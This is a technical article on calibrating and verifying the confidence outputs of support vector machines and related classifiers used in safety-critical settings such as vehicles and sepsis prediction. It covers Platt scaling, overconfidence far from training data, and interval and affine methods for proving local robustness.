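# Uncertainty estimates and verification for support vector machines, Gaussian processes and tree ensembles in safety-critical systems

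## What is a classifier's uncertainty, and why does safety depend on it?

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign an input, such as a camera image or a set of blood results, to one of a fixed number of classes. Most classifiers also output a number that engineers read as confidence. In a safety-critical system, one whose failure can kill or injure people or do severe damage, that number often determines what happens next, such as whether a vehicle brakes or a doctor starts treatment. How much trust the number deserves depends on how the classifier computes it and how far anyone can check it.

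Most research on the problem concerns neural networks. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021) reviewed 217 papers published between 2015 and 2020 and found little diversity in the types of model studied. But engineers also use or propose several older kinds of classifier for safety-critical work, and these compute confidence in quite different ways.

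### The model families

A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. For a new input $x$ it computes a decision function, a real number whose sign gives the class:

$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, k(x_i,x)+w_0$$

The $x_i$ are training examples and the $y_i$ are their labels, +1 or −1. The kernel $k$ measures how similar two inputs are. Training sets the constant $w_0$ and the weights $\alpha_i$. Only a subset of the examples, called the support vectors, have nonzero weights.

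A Gaussian process classifier also starts from a kernel, but instead of fitting a single function, it infers a probability distribution over an unobserved real-valued function, called the latent function. To make a prediction at $x$, it maps each plausible value of the latent function there to a probability and averages the results.

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold. Tree ensembles, which include random forests and boosted trees, combine many such trees. A random forest trains its trees on different random portions of the data and counts their votes. Boosting trains trees one after another, each to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs.

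Engineers have several reasons to keep using such models. The models can work with small data sets and with engineered features, which are quantities that a person chose to compute from the raw data. In *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception*, Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues trained detectors for traffic lights, cars and pedestrians on 700 or 750 image patches each. A support vector machine with a linear kernel reduces to one weighted sum, and a tree to a chain of comparisons, so both fit on small processors. Gaussian processes are the exception, since their standard form needs a matrix with a row and a column for every training example. Some of the models are also easier to analyse, although ensembles of trees are harder than single trees. According to Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, single decision trees are so much easier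 to verify than neural networks that researchers at first thought them uninteresting.

The Sepsis ImmunoScore is a hospital test for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues (2024), in *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*, trained a random forest on only 2,366 patient encounters, with 22 features such as age, vital signs and laboratory values. They then fitted a regression from the forest's output to the observed outcomes, calculating each patient's output only from trees that had not trained on that patient. The test gives each patient a probability of sepsis within 24 hours and one of four risk categories. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2024) authorised the test in April 2024 and noted in its order that a category that is too high can lead to unnecessary treatment, and one that is too low can delay treatment.

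Small datasets are only part of the explanation. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* describes a score that predicts intensive-care transfer or death within 24 hours for patients on ordinary wards. Its developers had data from 901,491 hospital admissions and still chose boosted trees.

### Four things that go by the name of confidence

A raw score is the number a model computes before it assigns a class, such as the value of the decision function $f(x)$ or the share of trees that vote for sepsis. A higher score usually means the class is more likely, but a decision function value of 2 has no unit, and when 80% of the trees vote for sepsis, the chance of sepsis is not necessarily 80%.

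A calibrated probability represents a frequency. Engineers commonly convert a raw score into a calibrated probability by fitting a curve on held-out data (labelled examples not used in training). The best-known method is Platt scaling, which fits a sigmoid curve to the scores of a support vector machine.

Distance from the training data is a separate measure. It indicates whether the training set contained anything like the current input, and it can be large when the raw score is most extreme. For example, a linear support vector machine's score grows steadily as an input moves away from the boundary, even into regions with no training data.

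Finally, there are guarantees on the error rate, which apply to a procedure over many inputs rather than to any single input. Conformal prediction, for example, outputs a set of classes that contains the true class at a chosen rate. The guarantee holds if the calibration data and the new data are exchangeable, which roughly means that their order carries no information.

### Calibration and how to measure it

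Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) point out in *Classifier Calibration* that the idea predates machine learning by decades. Lane (2025) gives an example in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*: if a classifier assigns a confidence of 0.7 to each of ten inputs and gets seven right, it is perfectly calibrated on that set. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, because a single prediction is either right or wrong, and neither outcome can match a confidence strictly between 0 and 1.

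Real classifiers seldom output the same number ten times, so the usual method sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ of the $N$ predictions fall into bin $b$, $\mathrm{acc}_b$ is the share of them that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ is their mean confidence. For a two-class problem, one can instead compare the stated probability of one class with how often that class occurs.

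For two classes, the Brier score is the mean of $(p_i-y_i)^2$, where $p_i$ is the stated probability and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and the score can be computed without grouping predictions into bins.

*The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* (Watson, Updike and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sepsis test had an expected calibration error of 0.038 and a Brier score of 0.165 on 6,027 patient encounters not used in training. Sepsis occurred in 35.2% of these encounters, so a program that outputs 0.352 for every patient would have a Brier score of 0.352 × 0.648, or about 0.23. The forest does considerably better than a program that uses only the overall sepsis rate.

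But that useless program would have an expected calibration error of zero. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) points out more generally that a model can be calibrated without being close to the true classifier. A low calibration error therefore means little unless we also know how well the model separates the cases.

The sepsis figures also call for caution because several of the study's authors work for Prenosis, the company behind the test, and because the study checked how well the score ranks patients within groups defined by sex, age and race, but not whether the probabilities hold within those groups. Probabilities can be correct on average across a set of people and still be wrong for groups within it. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a cancer-risk classifier that assigns 0.6 to a set of people, 60% of whom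 have cancer. Calibration is perfect, yet the set could consist of one half in which everybody has cancer and another in which only 20% do.

The Brier score of this set is 0.24, which the paper's decomposition splits into three parts. The calibration loss is 0. The grouping loss, which is the variance of the true probabilities among people with the same score, is 0.16, because the true probability in each half differs from the score of 0.6 by 0.4. The other 0.08 is irreducible loss, which would remain even if the classifier predicted the true probabilities, 1 and 0.2.

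That last part is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much data anyone collects, because people with identical measurements still differ in outcome. The 0.16 is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data or knowledge. A better-informed model could remove it by telling the two halves apart. A user who sees only the output "0.6" can't tell how much of each kind is present, and so can't tell which remedy is needed. More training examples reduce epistemic uncertainty, while aleatoric uncertainty calls for a new kind of measurement or a more cautious action.

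When there are more than two classes, the most common check covers only the class with the highest probability. Lane warns that this could matter in safety-critical applications, where the right action may depend on a less likely outcome with severe consequences. If a vehicle's classifier assigns 90% to "plastic bag", the probability it assigns to "child" within the remaining 10% also needs to be trustworthy.

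### Why average calibration gives no warning on an unfamiliar input

Every figure so far is an average over some test set. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model receives in use and the data its developers trained and tested it on. An average over the test data can fail almost completely to reflect this difference.

Suppose that one test input in a thousand shows a kind of object absent from the training set, and that the classifier labels all of these with a confidence of 0.99 but gets half of them wrong. They add at most about 0.001 × 0.49, or 0.0005, to the expected calibration error, which is too little to notice beside a typical value such as 0.038. If the test set contains no such objects, they add nothing. If the classifier is then used where such objects make up a tenth of its inputs, one answer in twenty will be wrong at a stated confidence of 0.99, even though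 the reported calibration error was correct for the test set.

Grimmett and colleagues argue that robots routinely face this problem because no training set fully represents a world that keeps changing. In their experiments, classifiers that distinguished two kinds of road sign without error also assigned one of those two labels to other kinds of sign, sometimes with great confidence.

Making confidence fall with distance from the training data is an obvious response, but it helps only if the distance is meaningful. The features and the kernel define that distance, and according to the same paper, nothing guarantees that a new kind of object will be far from the old ones by this measure.

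### The stop-or-go decision

How much do such errors matter? It depends on what the system does with the number. Take a vehicle that can either stop or go, and let $p$ be the probability of an obstacle ahead. If it goes, the expected cost is $p$ times the cost of a miss. If it stops, the expected cost is $(1-p)$ times the cost of a needless stop. Going is cheaper only when

$$p < \frac{C_{\text{stop}}}{C_{\text{stop}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

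If a missed obstacle and a needless stop are weighted equally, the vehicle should go only when the probability of an obstacle is below 0.5. If a miss is weighted three times as heavily as a needless stop, the threshold falls to 0.25. In their trials, Grimmett and colleagues weighted a miss up to ten million times as heavily, which lowers the threshold to about one in ten million.

Checking such a probability by experiment takes many cases. Suppose testers collect $n$ independent inputs for which the classifier's output was low enough for "go". If obstacles were present at the threshold rate $t$, the chance of finding none would be $(1-t)^n$, which drops below 5% once $n$ reaches roughly $3/t$.

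| Cost of a miss (needless stop = 1) | Go only if $p$ is below | Obstacle-free "go" cases needed to support the threshold at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 11 |
| 100 | about 0.01 | about 300 |
| 10,000 | about 0.0001 | about 30,000 |
| 10,000,000 | about 0.0000001 | about 30 million |

The larger the stakes, the more the decision depends on extreme probabilities that tests can hardly check. The standard measures do not help for such small probabilities. If a classifier outputs one in ten million where the truth is one in ten thousand, the gap adds at most 0.0001 to the expected calibration error, but the expected loss from going is 1,000 where the rule assumed about 1. Extreme values usually come from the tail of the curve the designer chose to turn scores into probabilities, not from data. A forest of 500 trees that reports its share of votes cannot output one in ten million, because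 its smallest value above zero is one in 500.

Raising the penalty for a miss won't fix a system that takes too many risks if its probability estimates are poor, because the decision rule multiplies the penalty by those estimates. If the system gives an obstacle a probability of zero, it will not avoid the obstacle, however large the penalty. A miss is also not always the more serious error. Grimmett and colleagues note that in an automatic emergency brake that backs up a human driver, a false alarm is worse.

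By the same arithmetic, a hospital that treats patients once their probability of sepsis reaches 20% counts a missed case as four times as bad as a needless treatment. Watson and colleagues calculate that, at this threshold, their score finds 3.6 more true cases per 100 patients than the best single competitor, with no more unnecessary interventions. Even so, 8% of the patients in the lowest risk category had sepsis. Anyone who thinks a missed case is more than about twelve times as bad as a needless treatment would, by this rule, treat them too. Under the FDA order, the score must not be the sole basis for judging whether a patient has sepsis.

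### Verification and testing

Since there are too few tests where the stakes are highest, we would like to prove properties of the classifier instead. This is possible in principle because a trained classifier is a fixed mathematical function. Testing checks the function's output on chosen inputs, while verification proves that a property holds for every input in a set, including those nobody will ever try. With 22 features and only ten possible values for each, such a set can contain $10^{22}$ inputs.

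Researchers most often try to prove a property called local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at an input $x$, for a distance $\varepsilon$, if it assigns the same class to every $x'$ with $\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon$. For a classifier of camera images, this could mean that changing each pixel's brightness by up to 2% never changes the class.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if it proves every true property, given enough time. Many tools are sound but incomplete because they use approximations that cover every possible output and some impossible ones as well. Suppose a program computes $x-x$ for some $x$ between 0 and 1. The result is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only intervals subtracts one range from another and obtains everything from −1 to 1. It therefore can't prove that the result stays below 0.5, and it raises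 a false alarm. Soundness comes first in safety work because reporting a false property as proved could lead to deaths, whereas a false alarm wastes effort.

A verifier's soundness can also depend on how it treats arithmetic. Urban and Miné observe that complete verifiers for neural networks typically prove their results for exact real numbers, whereas the computer that runs the network rounds at every step. Near a decision boundary, the program's output can therefore differ from the proven result. The same problem can arise for any classifier that runs in floating-point arithmetic.

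A bigger gap is that local robustness compares the classifier's answer at $x$ only with its answers nearby, not with the true class. A program that outputs "clear road" for every image is locally robust at every input and for every distance, but it misses every obstacle. Likewise, if a classifier wrongly labels an unfamiliar sign as a stop sign, a sound and complete verifier may well prove that it gives the same label to all nearby inputs. Proving correctness would require a formal definition of "obstacle" over all possible images, and we train classifiers because nobody could write one down.

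## What does a support vector machine's score say about its confidence?

The size of a support vector machine's score indicates how far an input lies from the decision boundary. Training sets the scale of that distance but does not relate it to how often inputs with a given score belong to each class. Converting scores into probabilities therefore requires a curve fitted with its own data and assumptions.

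### The decision function and the margin

The score $f(x)$ is the weighted sum of kernel values given earlier, plus a constant $w_0$ called the bias. The weights $\alpha_i$ of the support vectors are positive, so positive examples raise the score of a similar input and negative ones lower it.

With a linear kernel, the sum reduces to $f(x)=w\cdot x+w_0$, and an input's distance from the boundary is $|f(x)|/\lVert w\rVert$. Training sets the scale of $f$ by requiring $y_i f(x_i)\ge 1$ at every training example. The surfaces $f=1$ and $f=-1$ are then $2/\lVert w\rVert$ apart. The margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training examples, is half of that, or $1/\lVert w\rVert$, so a smaller $\lVert w\rVert$ means a wider margin. Other kernels give the same geometry in a space of transformed features.

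Real classes overlap, so training lets examples break the rule but penalises them with the hinge loss $\max(0,\,1-y f(x))$. The loss is 0 for an example with $yf=2$, 0.7 for one with $yf=0.3$, and 2 for one well on the wrong side, with $yf=-1$. Training minimises the average hinge loss plus a penalty on the size of the function, which in the linear case is a multiple of $\lVert w\rVert^2$. Examples beyond the strip on their own side have no loss and no weight, and deleting them would leave the classifier unchanged.

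### Why the score is not a probability

Suppose that a share $\eta$ of all inputs identical to $x$ are positive. They all receive the same score $t$, and for $t$ between −1 and 1 their average hinge loss is

$$\eta(1-t)+(1-\eta)(1+t)=1-(2\eta-1)\,t$$

This is a straight line in $t$, so the best score is at one end, +1 when $\eta$ is above one half and −1 when it is below. The best score is therefore the same whether 51% or 99% of such inputs are positive. The hinge loss is good for finding the more likely class, but the best score doesn't show how much more likely that class is.

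Squaring the hinge loss removes this defect. The best score becomes $t=2\eta-1$, from which anyone can recover $\eta=(1+t)/2$. The drawback is the number of support vectors, as Bartlett and Tewari (2007), in *Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities*, proved for a family of losses. A machine with few support vectors is sparse, and it computes its score faster. The two authors showed that, as the training set grows, every example in the range where the score reveals the probability becomes a support vector. If each input has a 10% chance of carrying the less likely label, their formulas give these results:

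| Loss | Probabilities recoverable from the score | Share of examples that become support vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | none | 20% |
| Two thirds hinge, one third squared hinge | between 0.25 and 0.75 | 40% |
| Squared hinge | all | 100% |

For the losses Bartlett and Tewari studied, the range of probabilities that can be recovered is centred on one half. As it widens, probabilities near zero and one are the last to be included. Bartlett and Tewari suggest that values above 0.95 may not matter much for prediction. But extreme probabilities matter a great deal in the stop-or-go decision, because costly misses push the threshold close to zero.

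These results assume unlimited data. With a finite training set, the penalty keeps $f$ smooth, so it must pass through the values between −1 and +1 rather than jump from one to the other. Inputs with scores near 0 therefore tend to be ambiguous, and in practice the score often ranks inputs reasonably well. Every method that converts scores into probabilities relies on this ranking, although the hinge loss does not guarantee it. If the scores bunched at −1 and +1, the converted scores could be perfectly calibrated and still give almost every input one of two probabilities.

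### Platt scaling

Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, considered training a kernel classifier to output probabilities directly, but noted that this would produce machines that are not sparse. He instead trained the support vector machine as usual and then fitted a sigmoid curve to its scores.

The first step is to score held-out examples, because training pushes its own examples towards the correct side, which makes their scores look better than those of new inputs. According to *Probability calibration* in the guide to the Python library scikit-learn, a curve fitted to training scores gives probabilities too close to 0 and 1. When data are scarce, cross-validation supplies held-out scores by splitting the data into, say, five parts and scoring each part with a machine trained on the other four.

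The second step is to choose $A$ and $B$ in

$$P(y=+1\mid x)\approx\frac{1}{1+\exp(A f(x)+B)}$$

$A$ is negative if higher scores go with the positive class, and its size sets the steepness of the curve. $B$ moves the curve sideways, so that the probability equals one half at $f=-B/A$. With $p_i$ as the probability the curve gives to example $i$, the fit minimises

$$F(A,B)=-\sum_i\bigl[t_i\log p_i+(1-t_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr]$$

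The targets $t_i$ are $(N_++1)/(N_++2)$ for positive examples and $1/(N_-+2)$ for negative ones, where $N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With 50 of each, the targets are about 0.98 and 0.02. If the scores separated the two classes perfectly, targets of exactly 1 and 0 would make the curve steeper without limit, while these softened targets still give the fit a finite solution.

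*A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines* (Lin, Lin and Weng, 2007) corrects faults in Platt's published pseudocode. When the code evaluated $F$ for new values of $A$ and $B$, it used the last example's target for every example. Its search was also not guaranteed to reach the minimum. Lin and colleagues proved that $F$ is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one, and replaced the search with a version of Newton's method that provably converges. They then compared the two algorithms, with the target bug already fixed, on 110 parameter settings for each of two data sets. Both algorithms reached the same value of $F$ on one data set, but on the other the old algorithm produced an average of 589 overflow errors and ended at a slightly worse value, while the new one produced no overflow errors.

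Another fault was in rounding. With $A=-64$, $B=0$ and a score of 1, the computed probability rounds to exactly 1, so the program computes $1-p$ as 0 instead of about $10^{-28}$. If the positive class means "road clear", the program gives an obstacle a probability of zero, and no penalty, however large, can affect the decision. Lin and colleagues avoid the subtraction by computing $1-p$ from an equivalent formula. A probability of $10^{-28}$ is no more believable than zero, but a large enough penalty can still change the decision.

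### Sigmoid or isotonic regression

The sigmoid is exactly right if the scores of each class follow a normal distribution and both distributions have the same variance. The logarithm of the odds is then a linear function of $f$, as the formula assumes. scikit-learn's guide warns that this can fail when one class is much rarer than the other.

The failure can be severe at high scores. Suppose the two classes are equally common and their scores are normally distributed. Positive scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, while negative scores have mean −1 and standard deviation 2, perhaps because the negatives include everything that is not a pedestrian. By Bayes' rule, an input with a score of 2 is positive with probability 0.79, but an input with a score of 5 is positive with probability only 0.06, because far more negatives than positives score that high. A rising sigmoid therefore assigns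 its highest probabilities of being positive to inputs that are mostly negative.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. It fits the non-decreasing step function that minimises the squared difference from the labels. Suppose six held-out examples, in order of increasing score, have labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third and fourth are in the wrong order, so the method averages them, and the fitted probabilities are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. It assigns a probability of 1 on the basis of only two positive examples. According to the guide, the method is more prone to overfitting on small data sets but should match or beat the sigmoid above roughly 1,000 examples. Venn–Abers prediction, a later refinement, outputs a pair of probabilities whose gap widens when data are few. Like the sigmoid, isotonic regression can't correct the pedestrian example, because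 its fitted probability can't fall as the score rises.

Both methods work fairly well on ordinary test data. Grimmett and colleagues cite a 2005 comparison by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, who found that support vector machines gave good probabilities after such a correction. But the comparison did not cover decisions made with these probabilities.

### More than two classes

A support vector machine separates two classes, so a problem with $K$ classes needs several machines. LIBSVM, the library behind scikit-learn's standard support vector classifier, trains one for each pair of classes, or $K(K-1)/2$ in all. Platt scaling turns each machine's score into $r_{ij}$, an estimate of the probability that the class is $i$, given that it is either $i$ or $j$. The library then searches for class probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$ that fit all the pairwise estimates as well as possible, by a method that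 Wu, Lin and Weng published in 2004:

$$\min_{p}\ \sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\bigl(r_{ji}\,p_i-r_{ij}\,p_j\bigr)^2\qquad\text{with } p_i\ge 0,\ \sum_i p_i=1$$

If the pairwise estimates favor class 1 over each of two other classes with probability 0.9, and those two are equally likely, the solution is 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09, which agrees with every pairwise estimate. The estimates can also contradict one another. If they favor class 1 over class 2, class 2 over class 3, and class 3 over class 1, each with probability 0.7, no set of class probabilities fits all three, and the method returns one third for each class, the same output as if every pair were tied.

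The machine that separates cars from bicycles was never trained on pedestrians, but it still outputs a number for one. That number does little harm if the other machines push the probabilities of car and bicycle towards zero, because it is multiplied by those probabilities in the sum. For an object that belongs to none of the $K$ classes, no machine has the relevant training, but the probabilities still have to add up to one.

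### How scikit-learn now treats built-in probabilities

For years, scikit-learn users could get these probabilities by setting `probability=True`. scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026) deprecates this option and schedules its removal for version 1.11. The stated reason is that the option is not thread-safe, so its results can be wrong when several threads run it at once. The release notes recommend a separate calibration class, `CalibratedClassifierCV`, with `ensemble=False`.

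For two classes, the new method follows the same procedure as the old one. It collects scores by cross-validation, fits one curve to all of them, and applies that curve to a machine trained on all the data. The curve is therefore fitted to scores from machines trained on only part of the data, but applied to a slightly different machine. Setting `ensemble=True` removes this mismatch by keeping each machine with its own curve and averaging their probabilities, but it takes more computing time.

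With the old option, the predicted class and the probability could also disagree, as a user described in an issue that the website Lightrun reposted as *API Inconsitency of predict and predict_proba in SVC*. The class came from the sign of $f$, which changes at 0, while the probability crosses one half at $-B/A$. With $A=-2$ and $B=0.4$, an input with a score of 0.1 gets the positive label but a 0.45 probability of being positive. If one part of a vehicle's software uses the label and another uses the probability, they can act on opposite conclusions.

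The calibration class always returns the label with the highest probability, so this conflict disappears. However, the decision boundary is no longer $f=0$, so a proof about the sign of $f$ doesn't necessarily apply to the label that the program outputs. With more than two labels, the probabilities may also change, because the calibration class fits one curve per label and rescales the results to sum to one instead of combining results from pairs of labels. A team that upgrades the library should repeat its calibration tests.

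### Inputs far from the training data

Both calibration methods use only the score, so two inputs with the same score get the same probability, even if one lies among thousands of training examples and the other resembles none of them. The probability given to an unfamiliar input therefore depends on how the kernel affects its score.

The Gaussian kernel $k(x_i,x)=\exp(-\lVert x_i-x\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$ fades to zero with distance. Far from all support vectors, every term in the sum vanishes and only the bias remains. If the bias is 0.5, $A=-2$ and $B=0$, the probability tends to

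$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-2\times 0.5)}\approx 0.73$$

The probability levels off quickly as inputs move away from the support vectors. Suppose the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 100. At a distance of four kernel widths ($4\sigma$) from the nearest support vector, the kernel sum is at most $100\,e^{-8}$, or about 0.03, in absolute value, so the probability lies between 0.71 and 0.75. All inputs farther away get practically the same probability. A scikit-learn user reported something similar in an issue that Lightrun reposted as *SVC's predict_proba(...) predicts the exact same probability for wildly different inputs*. The cause in that case is unconfirmed, but inputs far from all support vectors would produce this symptom.

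The 0.73 depends on the bias, which training sets to place the boundary well where the data are. It therefore doesn't estimate anything, including how common the positive class is in the training data or among unfamiliar objects. A machine without a bias, the form that Bartlett and Tewari analyse, would score 0 far from the data and, with $B=0$, give a probability of one half. That is more sensible, but an ambiguous input in the middle of the data would get the same probability.

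With a linear kernel, the score has no upper limit. A score of 5 gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-10})$, or 0.99995, and moving the input further in the same direction brings the probability arbitrarily close to 1. Moving the input parallel to the boundary leaves its score unchanged, however far it moves.

Neither machine's estimate reflects the lack of data at remote inputs. If positive again means "road clear", the Gaussian machine gives every remote input a 27% chance of an obstacle. A vehicle that weights a miss twice as heavily as a needless stop will stop only if that chance is above one third, so it drives on. The linear machine, at a score of 5, gives a chance of about 0.00005, and the vehicle drives on even if a miss counts 10,000 times as much as a needless stop.

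Grimmett and colleagues attribute this overconfidence far from the training data to the choice of a single boundary. Many boundaries separate the training data about equally well. These boundaries nearly coincide close to the training examples but diverge farther away, and training keeps only one. If two such boundaries give a remote input scores of +5 and −5, averaging their probabilities gives 0.5, whereas either one alone gives near certainty. Averaging the machines from cross-validation seldom helps much, because they share most of their training data and their boundaries tend to have similar orientations.

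### Bayesian readings, novelty checks and abstention

One remedy is to keep the hinge loss but average predictions over many functions. In *Bayesian Methods for Support Vector Machines* (2002), Sollich interpreted the trained machine as the single most probable function under a Gaussian process prior. The penalty on the function's size corresponds to the prior, and the hinge loss corresponds to the likelihood, which is the probability of the labels given the function. This defines a probability distribution over functions, and predictions can be averaged over it, as in a Gaussian process classifier. With a Gaussian kernel and no bias, the averaged probability returns to one half far from the data, which fixes the case that Platt scaling misses.

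The hinge loss does not correspond to a proper probability. If the likelihood of a label is $\exp(-\text{loss})$, the values for the two labels add up to 0.74 at a score of 0 and to 1.14 at a score of 1, when they should add up to 1 everywhere. Sollich proposed a way to normalise the model. Polson and Scott (2011) instead accepted an unnormalised "pseudo-likelihood" and found efficient algorithms for it. The resulting probabilities depend on such choices, so they still need checking against held-out data. Averaging over functions also gives up much of the speed that made sparse machines attractive. For someone who wants that average anyway, a Gaussian process classifier with an ordinary likelihood seems more direct.

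A one-class support vector machine leaves the classifier alone and adds a separate check for novelty. Schölkopf and colleagues introduced it in 2001. It trains without class labels and computes

$$g(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,k(x_i,x)-\rho$$

where $\rho$ is a threshold that training sets, and the system rejects an input as unfamiliar if $g(x)$ is negative. With a Gaussian kernel, $g$ tends to $-\rho$ far from the data, so the check rejects all remote inputs by design. A linear kernel spoils this, because the accepted region is then everything on one side of a flat surface, however distant.

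The designer chooses a number $\nu$, which caps the share of training examples that fall outside the accepted region. With $\nu=0.01$ and 10,000 examples, at most 100 fall outside. This limits false alarms on the training set, but it does not show how many new kinds of object the check will catch. A new object whose features resemble the old ones passes, and the classifier's probability for it is no better than it would be without the check. According to the release notes for scikit-learn 1.9, predictions from its fast linear one-class machine may change because that version corrected a factor of two in how the machine uses $\nu$.

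The simplest remedy is for the system to abstain when the probability is close to one half, and either hand the case to a person or take a cautious action. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and handing over has a loss of 0.2, naming the more likely class is worthwhile only when its probability exceeds 0.8, so the system abstains between 0.2 and 0.8. This removes many of the errors that come from overlapping classes but makes more work for whoever takes over. Conformal prediction can replace the hand-picked range with one that meets a chosen error rate, if the data are exchangeable.

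Grimmett and colleagues point out that this cautious action depends on mistakes lying in the middle of the probability range. For unfamiliar inputs, whether they do is largely luck. The Gaussian machine with a bias of 0.5 gives these inputs a probability of 0.73, which falls inside the band, so the system abstains. With a bias of 1, the probability would be 0.88, and the system would classify them all. The linear machine's 0.99995 also falls outside the band, and widening the band enough to include it would make the system abstain on almost everything else.

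## What can be proved about a support vector machine?

A verifier can often prove that a support vector machine assigns the same class to every input in a small region. With two classes and a linear kernel, the proof takes one line of arithmetic and succeeds whenever the property is true. Other kernels require approximations, so the proof may fail even when the property is true if the approximation is too coarse.

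### Linear machines

Suppose that each feature of an input $x$ may change by up to $\delta$. The score of a linear machine is $f(x)=w\cdot x+w_0$, so a change of $d_j$ in feature $j$ moves the score by $w_j d_j$. In the worst case, every feature moves by the full $\delta$ in whichever direction pushes the score towards zero. The total change is then $\delta$ times the sum of the absolute weights, written $\lVert w\rVert_1$, so the class stays the same as long as

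$$\delta<\frac{|f(x)|}{\lVert w\rVert_1}$$

The ordinary distance to the boundary, $|f(x)|/\lVert w\rVert$, can make an input seem safer than it is. Suppose an image has 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. An input with a score of 1 is then about 3.6 from the boundary. That is more than any single pixel can change, but a change of 0.13 in every pixel at once is enough to reach the boundary.

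The same reasoning produces a counterexample beyond the limit, since one can build the worst-case input and run the classifier on it. If brightness must stay between 0 and 1, each pixel moves as far as it is allowed to. Ranzato and Zanella (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, proved that a check of this kind is sound and complete for two classes, provided the program first combines the support vectors into the single weight vector $w$. Otherwise, each pixel occurs once per support vector in the sum, and simple interval arithmetic treats those occurrences as independent.

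### Running the classifier on a set of inputs

With other kernels, the weights no longer give the distance. The verifier has to show that the score keeps its sign throughout the region, and the score may have many local minima there. Ranzato and Zanella's program, SAVer, therefore computes a range that is certain to contain every score in the region, though it may be wider than necessary.

The method behind it is abstract interpretation, which Cousot and Cousot introduced in the late 1970s for analysing ordinary software. It runs a program on sets of inputs at once. Each operation gets a counterpart that takes descriptions of sets and returns a description covering every possible result, so the final description covers every possible result of the whole calculation. According to Urban and Miné, the aviation industry uses an analyser of this type, Astrée, to rule out run-time errors in C programs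 of up to a few million lines, with very few false alarms.

SAVer represents all the perturbed inputs as one set. It bounds the kernel value for each support vector, multiplies the bounds by the weights, and adds them up. If the resulting range lies entirely on one side of zero, this proves that all the perturbed inputs get the same class. If the range contains zero, SAVer returns "don't know".

The simplest description of a set is an interval for each feature. Interval arithmetic has the problem with $x-x$ described earlier, because it treats the two terms as independent. Affine forms avoid this by writing each feature as a centre plus a multiple of a symbol that ranges from −1 to 1. If $x=0.5+0.5\epsilon$, then $x-x$ is exactly zero because the symbols cancel.

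Multiplication creates squares and products of symbols, which an affine form cannot represent. The verifier replaces them with a constant and an error term. Ordinary affine arithmetic gives each error its own symbol, which takes a lot of computation when there are thousands of support vectors. SAVer uses reduced affine forms, which pool all the errors in a single symbol $\epsilon_r$ and add up their sizes. The forms stay the same length, but errors from different support vectors can no longer cancel. For a Gaussian kernel, SAVer also replaces the exponential function with a straight line plus an error term.

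### A proof with four support vectors

Ranzato and Zanella illustrate the difference with a small classifier whose kernel is the square of the product $x_i\cdot x$ and whose constant is 3.33. The input $(5,1)$ has a score of about 1.64. The region is a box of radius 1 around that point, so $x_1$ lies between 4 and 6 and $x_2$ between 0 and 2.

| Support vector | Weight, including the sign of its class | Kernel value over the box |
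|---|---|---|
| (8, 7) | 0.000536 | 1,024 to 3,844 |
| (10, −4) | −0.00378 | 1,024 to 3,600 |
| (8, 1) | −0.000923 | 1,024 to 2,500 |
| (9, −5) | 0.00417 | 676 to 2,916 |

Interval arithmetic multiplies each range by its weight and adds the results, which gives a score between −9.23 and 12.74. This interval contains zero, so it doesn't settle the sign of the score. The lower end combines the largest kernel value for the second support vector, which occurs at $(6,0)$, with the smallest for the fourth, which occurs at $(4,2)$, so no single input can produce it.

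The affine calculation starts from $x_1=5+\epsilon_1$ and $x_2=1+\epsilon_2$. For the second support vector, the kernel value becomes

$$(46+10\epsilon_1-4\epsilon_2)^2=2116+920\,\epsilon_1-368\,\epsilon_2+(10\epsilon_1-4\epsilon_2)^2$$

After multiplication by the weights, the $\epsilon_1$ term of this support vector is about −3.48, and that of the fourth is about +3.00, so they largely cancel. The total is

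$$1.635-0.681\,\epsilon_1+0.001\,\epsilon_2+0.753\,\epsilon_r$$

which lies between 0.20 and 3.07. Every score in the box is positive, and the class is proved.

The published calculation mistakenly takes the minimum of each squared remainder from the corners of the box. At the corners, $(10\epsilon_1-4\epsilon_2)^2$ is at least 36, but at the centre it is 0. With the correct minimum, the range is about 0.14 to 3.25, which still proves the class.

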